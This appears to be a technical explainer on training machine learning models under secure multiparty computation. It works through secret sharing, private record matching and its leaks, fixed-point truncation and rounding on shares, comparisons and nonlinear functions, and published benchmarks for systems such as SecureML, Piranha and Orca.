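The drawback is that every extra secret raises the degree of the curve. To pack s values with threshold t and still multiply them, t + s − 1 must be less than half the number of servers. Packing four values with a threshold of one takes nine servers. Without packing, the same nine servers could have a threshold of four. Zhou reports in *Private Neural Network Training with Packed Secret Sharing* that packing four values cut traffic by more than 20 per cent and sped up training by more than 10 per cent on a wide-area network. The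 gain is far from fourfold, partly because the servers must unpack the gradients before averaging them.

Zhou's 2026 system avoids this loss of threshold. It runs Shamir sharing over Galois rings, number systems whose elements each consist of several ordinary integers, and packs the values into a single element. Packing two values per element instead of one roughly halved the time and traffic needed for three passes of a small image model on a local network, from 7.84 to 3.86 hours and from 1.79 to 0.90 terabytes. The comparison favors packing, because the unpacked version used elements of the same size and left part of each one empty.

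### Different patients or different features

The three hospitals record the same features for different patients, so their data is divided by rows. To combine it, each server only has to append the shares it receives, as in *QUOTIENT* (2019), a two-server training system. However, a patient treated at two hospitals appears twice, and the hospitals cannot find such duplicates without comparing identifiers.

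Data can also be divided by columns, when several organisations hold different features of the same people. *Bifrost* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital with health records and a genomics company with genetic data that want to train a model of cancer risk. Neither has a complete training record, so they must first match their rows person by person without showing each other their lists of people.

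Suppose the hospital and the company each hold pairs of an identifier and a feature. The hospital has (aaa, 12), (bbb, 61), (ccc, 37) and (ddd, 49), and the company has (ddd, 13), (bbb, 51), (ggg, 28) and (eee, 36). The joined table should contain the rows (61, 51) and (49, 13), but only as shares, and neither side should learn that bbb and ddd matched.

Bifrost, the protocol that Chen and colleagues propose, relies on a form of encryption in which two parties can add and remove their own layers in any order. It works as follows:

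1. The hospital shuffles its identifiers, encrypts them with its secret key and sends them to the company.
2. The company shuffles them again, adds its own layer of encryption and returns them. It also sends its own identifiers, shuffled and encrypted with its key.
3. The hospital removes its own layer. Both lists are now under the company's key alone, so the same person appears as the same scrambled value in each. The hospital can pair up these values, but it cannot tell which patients they belong to, because it has neither the company's key nor its shuffle.
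4. The two sides run an oblivious shuffle, a protocol that turns each table of features into shares in an order that neither side knows. The pairs from step 3 show which shuffled rows to keep.

Matching 100 gigabytes of data over a wide-area network took 53.87 hours and 773.95 gigabytes of traffic with the best earlier protocol that produces the same kind of output. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Bifrost was 2.5 to 22 times faster, with 84 to 89 per cent less traffic. Bifrost handles two parties and assumes that both follow the protocol. *IDCloak* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) matches records among up to six parties under the same assumption, and keeps the identifiers secret even if all but one of the parties collude.

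### What matching reveals

Many systems reveal the matched identifiers to the participants, and even perfectly secure training afterwards cannot undo this. *Secure Machine Learning over Relational Data* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an insurer and a hospital. If the two organizations match their full lists, the insurer learns which of its customers have been patients at the hospital. If they match only patients with one disease, the insurer learns which of its customers have that disease.

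Bifrost hides the identifiers but reveals the number of matches. A protocol can hide the number too by padding the joined table with dummy rows to its largest possible size. Luo and colleagues add a secret-shared marker to each row, 1 for real and 0 for dummy. They point out that only a protocol that hides the number meets the strict definition of MPC. But the servers must also process the dummy rows, and Chen and colleagues found that removing them made later analysis up to 2.8 times faster.

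According to *AnonPSI* (2023), even a single count can expose individuals, especially when the overlap is small. If a participant submits one real person's identifier and fills the rest of its list with invented ones, a count of 1 means that the person is on the other list. With repeated runs, the participant can test people in groups. A count of zero means that nobody in the group is on the other list, and a count equal to the group's size means that everybody is. For any other count, the participant splits the group and tries again.

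Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested two attacks based on such counts in three realistic scenarios. The attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members of the other list on average. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, 135 runs exposed 25.9 tokens belonging to infected patients. The better attack used the fact that people with certain features were more likely to be on the list.

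Some protocols reveal more than a count. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) studies a protocol from Meta that matches people on several identifiers, such as email address and phone number. To save time, the protocol shows one party which scrambled values recur across the records. By choosing its input carefully, that party could partly reconstruct the other's records in one run while following the protocol. Meta's developers acknowledged the leak and said that no production system uses the protocol.

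Raguso and colleagues found no complete defence. Limiting the number of runs blocks attacks that need many runs but not those that need only one, and an attacker may get round the limit with false identities. Holding each party to a fixed list still allows attacks that use valid identifiers. Adding noise to the count helps, but some earlier attacks still worked against a noisy version. For a training project, the sensible course is to match once, on lists both sides fix beforehand, and to treat any request to rerun the match with a slightly different list as a new disclosure. For example, if the hospital adds one patient and the count rises by one, the hospital learns that the company has that patient too.

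### What usually stays public

The servers need to know which operations to perform, and they cannot let hidden data decide. The shape of the job is therefore usually public, including:

- the number of records from each hospital
- the number of features, with their names and formats
- the length of each text, if the records contain notes
- the type of model and the size of each layer
- the batch size and the number of training steps

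The number and length of records can be sensitive. In a study of one rare disease, the number of records a hospital contributes reveals how many patients it has with that disease, and a long clinical note may suggest a complicated case. The hospital can hide both by adding dummy records up to a round number and padding notes with blank text to a common length, but the servers then spend time processing the padding.

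The number of training steps can also leak information, because ordinary training often stops once the model no longer improves, and when that happens depends on the data. Luo and colleagues fix the number in advance, following SecureML, an early two-party training system. The hospitals may then train for too long or too short a time unless they agree to reveal some measure of progress during training.

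### Cleaning and checking records that nobody can see

Data scientists normally plot the data to find errors, such as a patient aged 999 because somebody used 999 for "unknown". Each hospital can do this with its own rows before splitting them into shares. Problems that show up only in the pooled data, such as one hospital's values being twice as high as the others', are harder to catch, because somebody has to think of the check in advance and program it to run on shares.

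Researchers have given preprocessing little attention. *Privacy-Preserving Feature Selection with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2021) introduced a method for selecting the most useful features while the data stays in shares, and listed outliers and missing values among the problems that still needed protocols. *Privacy Preserving Data Imputation via Multi-party Computation for Medical Applications* (2024) still described preprocessing as overlooked. It presents ways to fill gaps in hidden medical records with the mean or median, a prediction from the other features, or values from similar patients.

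Simple format checks are easier. To check that a hidden entry b is 0 or 1, the servers compute b × (1 − b) on shares and open the result, which is zero only for those two values when the modulus is prime. To check that an age lies between 0 and 120, they compare it with both limits and open only whether it passed. A cheating hospital may also send faulty shares. In replicated sharing, two servers hold each piece, so they can compare copies. In Shamir sharing, the servers can check that the shares lie on a polynomial of the right degree. Two additive shares allow no such check, because any pair adds up to some value.

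A hospital can also bind itself to its data with a commitment, a short fingerprint computed from the data and a random number. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, and the hospital cannot later find different data that matches it. In *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), each data holder sends a commitment to the servers, which check the shared records against it. The holder can then confirm that its commitment is on the list the servers used. Standard fingerprint functions such as SHA-256 require considerable computation to check on shares, so *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) presents functions better suited to MPC.

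Commitments also let the parties investigate problems later. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes Cerebro, a system for joint training in which any party can demand an audit if the model behaves oddly. Everyone then resubmits their data, and the system checks it against the original commitments. The audit catches a hospital that swapped its records after committing, but not one that committed to correctly formatted fake records from the start.

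## Computing one gradient update on shares

Two servers, A and B, now hold the hospitals' records as shares. To learn from a record, they must compute a prediction, an error, a gradient and a new weight without either server seeing any of these numbers. Linear regression is the simplest model with all four steps. It is logistic regression without the S-shaped curve, so its prediction is the weighted sum of the features.

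This example uses only the scaled age, x = 1.5, and the outcome, y = 1, from the same patient record. The model has one weight, w = 0.5, and the learning rate is also 0.5. In ordinary arithmetic, the prediction is 0.75, the error is −0.25, the gradient is −0.25 × 1.5 = −0.375, and the new weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.6875. The servers should compute the same weight.

### Sums need no messages, but products do

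The servers can add shared numbers, and add or multiply by public ones, without exchanging messages. To add two shared numbers, each server adds its own two shares. The results are shares of the sum because the four original shares add up to it. To multiply a shared number by a public one, each server multiplies its share by that number. To add a public number to a shared one, only one server adds it to its share, since otherwise it would count twice.

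Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. In shares, xw is (x_A + x_B)(w_A + w_B), which expands to include the terms x_A·w_B and x_B·w_A. Each of these terms multiplies a number that only A holds by a number that only B holds, and neither party can send its share to the other without revealing the secret.

This is where the servers use up a multiplication triple, their ready-made shares of random a and b and of c = ab. They open two differences, d = x − a and e = w − b. Since x = a + d and w = b + e,

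xw = (a + d)(b + e) = ab + db + ea + de = c + db + ea + de

After the opening, both servers have d and e, so every term on the right is a shared number, a shared number times a public one, or a public number. Each server on its own computes its share of xw, and only one of them adds de.

In the encoding with 4 fractional bits and modulus 65,536, x is 24 and w is 8. With the triple 7, 5, 35, the calculation looks like this:

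| Value | In the clear | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 24 | 50,000 | 15,560 |
| w | 8 | 20,000 | 45,544 |
| a | 7 | 30,000 | 35,543 |
| b | 5 | 12,000 | 53,541 |
| c = ab | 35 | 34,629 | 30,942 |
| d = x − a (opened) | 17 | 20,000 | 45,553 |
| e = w − b (opened) | 3 | 8,000 | 57,539 |
| xw = 35 + 17·5 + 3·7 + 17·3 | 192 | 1,000 | 64,728 |

Opening d is safe because neither server knows a, so a hides x just as a hospital's random draw hides an entry. The same holds for e and w. The toy triple uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic readable, but it would be unsafe in practice. If the servers knew that a was always below 10, they could infer from d = 17 that x lies between 17 and 26. In real triples, a and b are drawn from the whole ring of integers the modulus allows, here 0 to 65,535. Like the hospital's draws, a must also be new for every entry.

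Three servers with replicated sharing can multiply without triples, because some server already holds both pieces for each of the nine products. Each server adds up three of these products, and the three totals are additive shares of the result. To restore the replicated form, each server must send its total to a neighbour, but the total could reveal something about the inputs. *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference* (Li, Duan and colleagues) describes the usual remedy. Each pair of neighbours holds a common key, and the servers use these keys to generate three random masks that add up to zero. Each server adds its mask to its total before sending it, and the masks cancel when the totals are summed. Each server sends one number per multiplication.

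### From the product to the new weight

Like any product of two encoded numbers, 192 has twice as many fractional bits as it should, so the servers have to divide it by 16 to get 12, the encoding of 0.75. Without this truncation, the numbers would exceed the modulus after a few multiplications.

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) introduced local truncation, which lets the servers scale down a shared value without exchanging messages. Server A divides its share by 16 and drops the remainder, so 1,000 becomes 62. Server B reads its share as a negative number, 64,728 − 65,536 = −808, and does the same, which gives −50. The new shares add up to 12.

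The rest of the update goes as follows:

1. The servers subtract the shared outcome, 16, from the prediction, 12. A computes 62 − 33,107 and B computes −50 − 32,445. After wrapping round, they hold 32,491 and 33,041, which are shares of −4, or −0.25.
2. They multiply the error by x, which needs a second triple. In this triple they can keep a = 7, because x − a is already open and opening it again reveals nothing new. They need a fresh b and c, for example 9 and 63. The error minus 9 is −13, and 63 + 17·9 − 13·7 − 17·13 = −96.
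3. Truncation turns −96 into −6, the encoded gradient, which stands for −0.375.
4. They multiply the gradient by the learning rate and subtract the result from the weight: 8 + 3 = 11, which stands for 0.6875.

The learning rate is public, but multiplying by a fraction would normally require another truncation. According to *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning*, SecureML avoids this by making the learning rate divided by the batch size a power of two, so the servers only have to drop a few more bits. In the example, dropping five bits instead of four from −96 gives −3 directly.

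### When local truncation fails

The shares of 192 could just as easily have been 100 and 92. Server A then truncates 100 to 6. Server B treats 92 as 92 − 65,536 = −65,444 and truncates it to −4,090. The truncated shares sum to −4,084 instead of 12, so the prediction is −255.25 instead of 0.75.

The method relies on B's share being large enough to represent a negative number that cancels most of A's share. Here the servers' two readings add up to −65,344, which is 65,536 (the modulus) less than the correct value of 192. Truncation divides the readings by 16 without first adding the modulus, so the result is off by 65,536/16 = 4,096.

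For a product of 192, this happens whenever A's share is between 0 and 192, which is 193 of the 65,536 possible values, or about one in 340. In general, the probability is close to the size of the encoded product divided by the modulus. SecureML proves that if the encoded product is at most 2^k and the modulus is 2^L, the result is off by more than one unit with probability at most 2^(k+1−L).

Real systems make failures rare by using a much larger modulus. Xie uses a modulus of 2^64 and 16 fractional bits, and estimates the failure probability for a product x at |x|/2^31. A product of 1 fails about one time in two billion, and a product of 1,000 about one time in two million. But a single failure shifts the result by about four billion, and one training step can involve many millions of products.

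In *Curl*, Santos, Mouris and colleagues measured how often truncation fails in CrypTen, a widely used software package from Facebook. They did 30 runs, each with about a million (2^20) truncations of 48-bit products on a 64-bit ring. An average of 15.83 truncations failed per run, compared with an expected 16. A single query to GPT-2, a small language model, requires more truncations than one of these runs.

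More fractional bits make failures more frequent, because each additional bit doubles both factors and so quadruples the encoded product. With 26 fractional bits on a 64-bit ring, Xie's estimated failure probability for a product of 1 rises to one in 2,048. Piranha, a well-known training system for graphics processors, recommended this setting. *SoK: Truncation Untangled* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025) reports that later researchers found that Piranha's experiments had concealed the failures by not drawing the shares at random, and that about 15 bits would have been appropriate. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) found incorrect precision settings in many published systems and traced most of them to simplified implementations. Anyone who copies a precision setting from a paper should check that its tests used properly random shares.

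Failures do more damage in training than in inference, because they affect all later steps. Many optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, keep a running average of past gradients, and a wildly wrong gradient distorts this average for a long time. Xie keeps local truncation but has the servers check the size of each gradient on shares. The check produces a hidden bit, which is 0 if the gradient is implausibly large, and a 0 cancels the update. Neither server learns which updates were cancelled.

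### The dispute over rounding

The next prediction for the same patient is 24 × 11 = 264, and 264/16 is 16.5, which has no exact encoding. Local truncation returns 16 or 17 with equal probability, depending on the shares. In general, it rounds up with probability equal to the fraction that the servers drop.

This random rounding, called stochastic or probabilistic truncation, suits training because it doesn't always discard small updates. If an update is a quarter of a unit, rounding to the nearest unit loses it every time, whereas random rounding adds a whole unit one time in four. Santos and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and others using 16-bit numbers with 12 fractional bits. Training with random rounding was almost as accurate as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while training with rounding to nearest failed. The choice seems to matter less at higher precision. In 28 comparisons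 in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2021), each method did better in 13, and two were ties.

The security problem is that in local truncation the shares determine the rounding direction, whereas a trusted party would flip a coin that nobody else sees. If the last four bits of server A's share are worth 8 or more, 264 becomes 16, and otherwise it becomes 17. Server A can therefore tell which way any value it suspects would have rounded.

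Li and colleagues pointed out this flaw in a related family of protocols. In these, the servers open x + r for a random r, truncate the opened number, and subtract a truncated r, so the same r both hides x and decides the rounding. The proof uses a value exactly halfway between two units. In the real protocol, that value and what the corrupted server saw determine the result, whereas in the ideal version a fresh coin toss decides it, which no simulator can predict from the server's inputs and outputs. The protocols therefore fail the standard security test even against a passive adversary, though the proof doesn't provide a way to recover anybody's data.

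Exact truncation is deterministic because it always rounds down, but it requires comparisons. Li and colleagues counted the AND operations (products of single bits) needed for one query to an image model. For ResNet-50, the count rose from 1.2 billion with random rounding to 4.3 billion with exact truncation, and for the smaller SqueezeNet it rose from 0.6 to 1.0 billion.

In *Orca*, Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended the criticism to local truncation. They wrote that all earlier work on secure training with fixed-point numbers had used insecure rounding. Their two-server protocol draws a separate random number s for each truncation and rounds up if s is smaller than the part to be dropped. Neither server knows s, so neither can predict which way the result will round. This takes one extra comparison, on only as many bits as the servers drop.

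Santos and colleagues responded by changing the definition instead of the protocol. In their version, the trusted party picks a random cutoff, rounds up if the dropped part exceeds it, and tells the attacker the cutoff. They proved that a protocol by Escudero and others, one of those that open x + r, meets this definition against passive adversaries. They also argued that the cutoffs reveal no more than random rounding does, since anyone who sees the same value rounded many times can estimate the dropped part from how often it was rounded up.

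The theorem covers only the protocol by Escudero and others, although Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues summarise this reply as showing that all earlier truncation schemes can be proven secure. Santos and colleagues say that several similar protocols also qualify after adjustments. They don't prove CrypTen's local truncation secure, and they rejected it for their own system because of its errors. A project that uses local truncation should therefore not claim full simulation security based on this result. A project can make that claim if it uses the protocol by Escudero and others, provided it lists the cutoffs among the things the servers learn.

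Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues sort truncation methods by how they round and how much slack they need, meaning spare bits between the largest value and the modulus:

| Method | Rounding | Slack | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local truncation | Random | Many bits, or large errors become common | None between two servers |
| Random truncation with reduced slack | Random | One bit | A few rounds |
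| Exact truncation | Always down | None | Circuits on individual bits, with more rounds for longer numbers |
| Exact truncation with slack | Always down | One bit | Less than exact truncation without slack |

### Whole batches at once

Training multiplies whole matrices. A batch of 128 records with 100 features each is a matrix X with 128 rows and 100 columns. If the first layer of a neural network has 50 neurons, its weights form a matrix W with 100 rows and 50 columns. Computing XW takes 640,000 products of single numbers. If each product used a separate triple, the servers would have to open 1.28 million differences.

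A matrix triple does the same job with far fewer opened values. It consists of shares of two random matrices A and B and of their product C = AB. The servers open X − A and W − B, and the earlier formula still works as long as the matrices are multiplied in the right order. Each entry of X and W needs only one mask, however many products it appears in, so the servers open 12,800 + 5,000 = 17,800 differences.

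The servers also need only 6,400 truncations instead of 640,000, because each entry of XW is a sum of 100 products and they can add the products before truncating the total. Each entry then has one rounding error instead of 100.

### Finding the sign of a hidden number

Neural networks also need comparisons, but addition and multiplication are poorly suited to these. To test whether x is less than y, the servers compute x − y and check whether the result is negative, which in this encoding means that its top bit is 1. But neither server can read this bit from its own share.

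The error of −4, for instance, has the shares 32,491 and 33,041. The top bit is worth 32,768, so it is 0 in A's share and 1 in B's. The remaining bits are worth 32,491 and 273, which add up to 32,764. This is less than 32,768, so nothing carries into the top position and the top bit of the sum is 1. If the error had been +4 and A's share 8 higher, the lower bits would have added up to 32,772, which would have carried a 1 into the top position and made the top bit 0. The sign can thus depend on a carry that starts in the lowest bits, which is why a comparison takes so much more work than a multiplication.

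To find the carry, the servers add their shares in binary while keeping every bit hidden. Each server splits each bit of its share into two random bits that add up to it modulo 2. The servers can add hidden bits modulo 2 without communicating, but multiplying two of them uses a triple made of bits. At each position, the carry is 1 if at least two of A's bit, B's bit and the carry from the position below are 1.

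Going through a 64-bit number one position at a time would take more than 60 rounds of messages. A better circuit computes the carries for pairs of positions, then for groups of four, and so on, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length. According to Li and colleagues, the best three-server methods need about 3k AND operations to compare k-bit numbers, or 192 for 64-bit numbers.

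The servers end up with two bits, s_A and s_B, whose sum modulo 2 is the sign. To use the sign in ordinary arithmetic, they convert it with the formula s_A + s_B − 2·s_A·s_B, which takes one more multiplication.

Several methods reduce the communication or the number of rounds that a comparison needs. If a value is known to be small, the servers can compare only the lowest bits of each share. Xie found that a comparison on 32-bit shares needs less than half the communication of one on 64-bit shares, and one on 16-bit shares needs about a fifth. SecureML used a garbled circuit, in which one server encrypts the entire comparison as a set of tables and the other evaluates it without exchanging messages for every carry. *MIZAR* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for three servers that takes the same number of rounds whatever the length of the numbers. On graphics processors,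 it was 2 to 2.5 times faster than the best comparable system, with 2 to 3.5 times less traffic.

### ReLU, sigmoid and softmax

Most neurons apply a function called ReLU to their weighted sum, x. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. To do this on shares, the servers compute a hidden bit b, which is 1 if x is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and multiply it by x. They multiply even when b is 0, because skipping this step would reveal the sign of x.

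Logistic regression needs the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve given by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The simplest replacement, from SecureML, has three straight pieces: 0 below −1/2, x + 1/2 in the middle, and 1 above 1/2. Evaluating it takes two comparisons and two multiplications, according to Jagielski and colleagues.

This approximation can be crude. If the example record were used for logistic regression, its weighted sum of 0.75 would give a probability of 0.68 under the true curve but 1 under the three-piece version. Since the outcome is also 1, the computed error would be 0 and the weight would not change, although the true error is −0.32.

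Networks that choose among more than two classes usually end with softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. To stop the exponentials from overflowing the modulus, the servers first subtract the largest score from every score, so that no exponential exceeds 1. Finding the largest score takes more comparisons.

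Jagielski and colleagues describe common ways to compute the two difficult parts using only additions and multiplications. For the exponential, some systems compute 1 + x/256 and square the result eight times, which gives (1 + x/256)^256. For x = 1, this gives 2.713 instead of the true value, 2.718. The approximation fails for very negative inputs. Below −512, it grows as x decreases instead of shrinking towards 0.

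The servers divide by multiplying by a reciprocal. To find 1/x, they start from a rough guess y and repeatedly replace it with y·(2 − x·y). For x = 4, the starting formula used in CrypTen gives 0.094, and the next values are 0.152, 0.212, 0.244 and 0.250, the true value. Systems typically run ten iterations, each with two multiplications that must run one after the other.

Keller and Sun compute exponentials more precisely by using the bits of the exponent. They first rewrite e^x as a power of two. To compute 2^5.5, for example, the servers split 5.5 into 5 and 0.5. In binary, 5 is 101, so the first 1 contributes a factor of 16 and the last 1 a factor of 2, for a product of 32. For each hidden bit, the servers compute a number that equals the bit's factor if the bit is 1 and 1 if the bit is 0, then multiply these numbers together. They approximate 2^0.5 with a polynomial, and multiplying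 that by 32 gives about 45.25.

The traffic needed for a single operation also depends heavily on the trust assumptions. In the same measurements, one exponential took 16 kilobits among three servers with passive security and 323 kilobits with active security. Between two servers, it took 813 kilobits with passive security and 121,747 kilobits, or about 15 megabytes, with active security.

SecureML avoided exponentials in softmax by using a formula based on ReLU. Keller and Sun found that this lowers accuracy too much to justify the time it saves. Jawalkar and colleagues instead convert the scores to floating-point numbers, compute softmax on those, and convert the result back, because floating-point numbers can represent very small and very large values equally well. Each operation takes much more computation this way, but training needs softmax only once per record in each pass.

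Santos and colleagues replace such formulas with lookup tables. Suppose a public table lists a function's value for each of eight inputs, and the hidden input is 5. A dealer has given the servers shares of a random position, say 3, and of a list that contains a 1 at position 3 and zeros elsewhere. The servers open the difference, 5 − 3 = 2, and each server shifts its shares of the list by two places. The 1 is now at position 5, so taking the dot product of the list and the table gives shares of the table's entry for 5.

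A table with an entry for every 64-bit number would be too long to use, so Santos and colleagues compress it. In the simplest version, they replace neighbouring entries with their average, which loses little accuracy when the function is smooth. For logarithms and reciprocals, their method needed up to 19 times fewer rounds and less traffic than CrypTen's formulas.

### Passing the error back through a layer

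In a network with several layers, the servers can compute the error directly only at the output, so they use backpropagation to work out how much each earlier weight contributed to it. For example, consider a network with two layers of one neuron each. The input is 1.5 and the first weight is 0.5, so the weighted sum is 0.75, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the second weight is 2, the prediction is 1.5. If the true value is 1, the error is 0.5.

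The gradient for the second weight is the error times that weight's input, 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. To reach the first layer, the servers multiply the error by the second weight, which gives 1, and then by the slope of ReLU. This slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the servers can reuse the hidden bit b from the forward pass instead of running another comparison. Here b is 1, so the gradient for the first weight is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. If the weighted sum had been negative, b would have been 0 and the first weight would have stayed the same, but the servers wouldn't have known.

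For a full layer with inputs X and weights W, the steps are:

- Forward: Z = XW, then ReLU, which also produces a matrix of hidden bits b.
- Backward: the servers receive shares of G, the gradient for the layer's output, and multiply each entry by the matching bit to get D.
- The gradient for the weights is XᵀD, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.
- The gradient for the layer below is DWᵀ.

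Each layer therefore needs three matrix products, each followed by truncation. The products share matrices, so the servers can open the masked inputs X − A and masked weights W − B once in the forward pass and reuse them in the backward pass. They then have to open only one more masked matrix, for the output gradient D. The first layer does not need the product that passes the gradient down, because there is no layer below it to train.

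The update rule can also involve functions that are difficult to compute on shares. Plain gradient descent only multiplies by a public learning rate, but the popular Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, which requires an inverse square root for every weight at every step. The squares can also be too small for the encoding. With 16 fractional bits, the smallest positive number is about 0.000015, so the square of a 0.001 gradient, 0.000001, usually rounds to zero and adds nothing to the average.

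In Xie's system for adapting a language model, matrix products accounted for only 9 per cent of the communication in a training step when standard methods were used, and softmax and two other nonlinear functions accounted for nearly all the rest. The share of matrix products is unusually low because most of the model's weights are public, and multiplying by public weights needs no communication. Xie's replacements for the nonlinear functions approximate each one only over a short interval. They use exact formulas to bring other inputs into that interval or to handle them directly, so they stay accurate on the extreme values that training produces.

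### Comparing with prepared keys

When there are two servers and a dealer, function secret sharing can replace comparison by bits. The function that the dealer splits is the question of whether a number is below a secret limit. A comparison in the system by Jawalkar and colleagues works like this:

1. Before training, the dealer draws a random mask r and makes two keys, one for each server. Together the keys encode the question "is this number below r?", but neither key on its own reveals r.
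2. During training, the servers open x + r. As with triples, the random mask hides x.
3. Each server applies its key to the opened number, without sending anything. The two results are shares of the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
4. The servers repeat this with a number half the ring away and combine the answers to get shares of b.

Suppose x is −4 and r is 50,000. The servers open 49,996, and the number half the ring away is 17,228. Both are below r, so both answers are 1. The bit b is the second answer minus the first, plus 1 if the second number is at least 32,768, all modulo 2. This gives b = 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so x is negative. If x is 4, the opened number is 50,004, which is not below r, and b = 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The servers see only shares of the individual answers.

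To apply a key, a server walks down a binary tree, one level for each bit of the opened number. At each level, it stretches a random seed into a longer one and adjusts it with a correction stored in the key. This takes computation but no communication. For a 64-bit ReLU, Jawalkar and colleagues' protocol needs one round with two bits of traffic, apart from opening the masked input and result, but each server has to store a one-time key of nearly a kilobyte.

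At a kilobyte per ReLU, the keys become large. The best earlier protocols of this kind needed 34.66 gigabytes of keys for one training step on 100 small colour images, with a network of about 200,000 weights. Jawalkar and colleagues reduced this to 11.51 gigabytes, partly by combining truncation with ReLU. With 24 fractional bits, a 64-bit product has only 40 bits left after truncation, so the servers can compare 40 bits instead of 64, which takes a shorter key. The keys for many steps still don't fit in memory, so the servers read them from disk, loading the keys for the next step while they compute the current one.

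Jawalkar and colleagues also compared their system with Piranha on a larger network, using the same approximations in both. One training step required 1.85 gigabytes of traffic between the servers, compared with 17.1 for Piranha. But the dealer also had to send the servers about 15.1 gigabytes of keys for each step. Sending those keys over a 293 megabit-per-second connection would take 422 seconds, while the step took 38 seconds. The reduced traffic therefore helps only if the keys arrive before training starts, or if the dealer has a much faster connection to the servers than they have to each other.

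## Running a full training job: time, traffic and accuracy

A training run repeats the model update hundreds or thousands of times, and every repetition adds traffic, waiting time and rounding errors. The run can therefore take far too long, or rounding errors can make the finished model useless. Published training times depend heavily on the task, the hardware and the trust assumptions, so they are hard to interpret without those details.

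### From handwritten digits to small photographs

Mohassel and Zhang presented SecureML in 2017 as the first privacy-preserving system for training neural networks. It used two servers. According to figures collected by Keller and Sun, one pass through MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits commonly used to test such systems, took SecureML 283 seconds online, plus 19,333 seconds to make the triples. SecureML reached its reported accuracy of 93.4 per cent after 15 passes, which at that rate would take 71 minutes online, or 3.4 days including the triples.

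Papers on several later systems reported accuracy from training in the clear and measured only speed under MPC. Keller and Sun measured both under MPC. They trained LeNet, a small image network, to 99.2 per cent accuracy in about 3.5 hours, using three servers and a threshold of one. That was within 0.2 per cent of the same network trained in the clear. The network reached 99 per cent in about an hour. Each pass took 513 seconds and 765 gigabytes of traffic, so the full run of 25 passes moved about 19 terabytes.

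Other groups turned to graphics processors (GPUs), whose fastest routines work on floating-point numbers instead of the large integers that shares consist of. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) cuts each 64-bit integer into 16-bit blocks, which floating-point routines can multiply exactly. Its three servers needed 11.3 seconds for one update of AlexNet, a larger image network, on a batch of 128 small photographs. Falcon, an earlier system without GPUs, needed 6.9 minutes. At those speeds, 100 passes through 100,000 photographs would take about 10 days with CRYPTGPU and 375 with Falcon. These totals are projections from single updates, so they have no accuracy figure. Tan and colleagues found that private training was still roughly 2,000 times slower than ordinary training on a GPU.

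Watson, Wagh and Popa (2022) reported training a realistic image network from start to finish in a little over a day using Piranha, a platform that runs existing two-, three- and four-party protocols on GPUs. The network reached 55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, compared with 67 per cent in ordinary training. Jawalkar and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to Piranha's approximations, and add that its softmax reveals intermediate values.

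Orca, the researchers' own system, reached 59.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 45 minutes and 69 per cent in 112 minutes. Much of the gain over Piranha came from using a smaller network, with about 200,000 weights instead of over 100 million. Orca could train it because Orca follows the ordinary training method closely. With Piranha's approximations, the small network scored 10 per cent, which is no better than random guessing. When both systems used the same approximations on Piranha's large network, Orca was about seven times faster.

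| System | Computing parties | Task | Accuracy | Time | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureML, 2017 | Two | MNIST, 15 passes | 93.4% | 3.4 days, of which 71 minutes online | Not given |
| CryptGPU, 2021 | Three | AlexNet, 100,000 photographs, 100 passes | Not measured | About 10 days (projected) | About 545 TB (projected) |
| Keller and Sun, 2022 | Three | MNIST, 25 passes | 99.2% | 3.5 hours | About 19 TB |
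| Piranha, 2022 | Two and a dealer | CIFAR-10 | 55% | 19.5 hours online | 65 TB |
| Orca, 2024 | Two and a dealer | CIFAR-10, 2 passes | 59.6% | 45 minutes online | 0.7 TB |
| Orca, 2024 | Two and a dealer | CIFAR-10, 5 passes | 69% | 112 minutes online | 1.7 TB |

Orca's reported training times exclude the dealer's work. Two passes over the training data take 1,000 updates, and each update uses 11.51 gigabytes of keys per server, so each server needs about 11.5 terabytes of keys before it can start. Sending that over the 9.4 gigabit-per-second network used in the tests would take 2.7 hours, more than three times as long as the training itself. Jawalkar and colleagues left out ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, because training on it would still take years.

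### What more parties and stronger guarantees add

Keller and Sun ran the same LeNet job under several trust assumptions, all on a local network. They estimated most of the figures from ten updates:

| Computing parties | Colluding parties tolerated | Time per pass | Traffic per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 minutes | 0.8 TB |
| 4, active security | 1 | 20 minutes | 2.9 TB |
| 3, active security | 1 | 1.4 hours | 9.1 TB |
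| 10 | 4 | 36 hours | 434 TB |
| 2, no dealer | 1 | 2.3 days | 52 TB |
| 3 | 2 | 4.1 days | 272 TB |
| 10 | 9 | 33 days | 13,900 TB |

For the three hospitals, the choice of threshold matters most. If they compute among themselves and each wants protection against the other two, a pass takes about 700 times as long as with a threshold of one, before adding any protection against active cheating. A fourth server looks worthwhile, because computation with active security ran about four times faster on four servers than on three.

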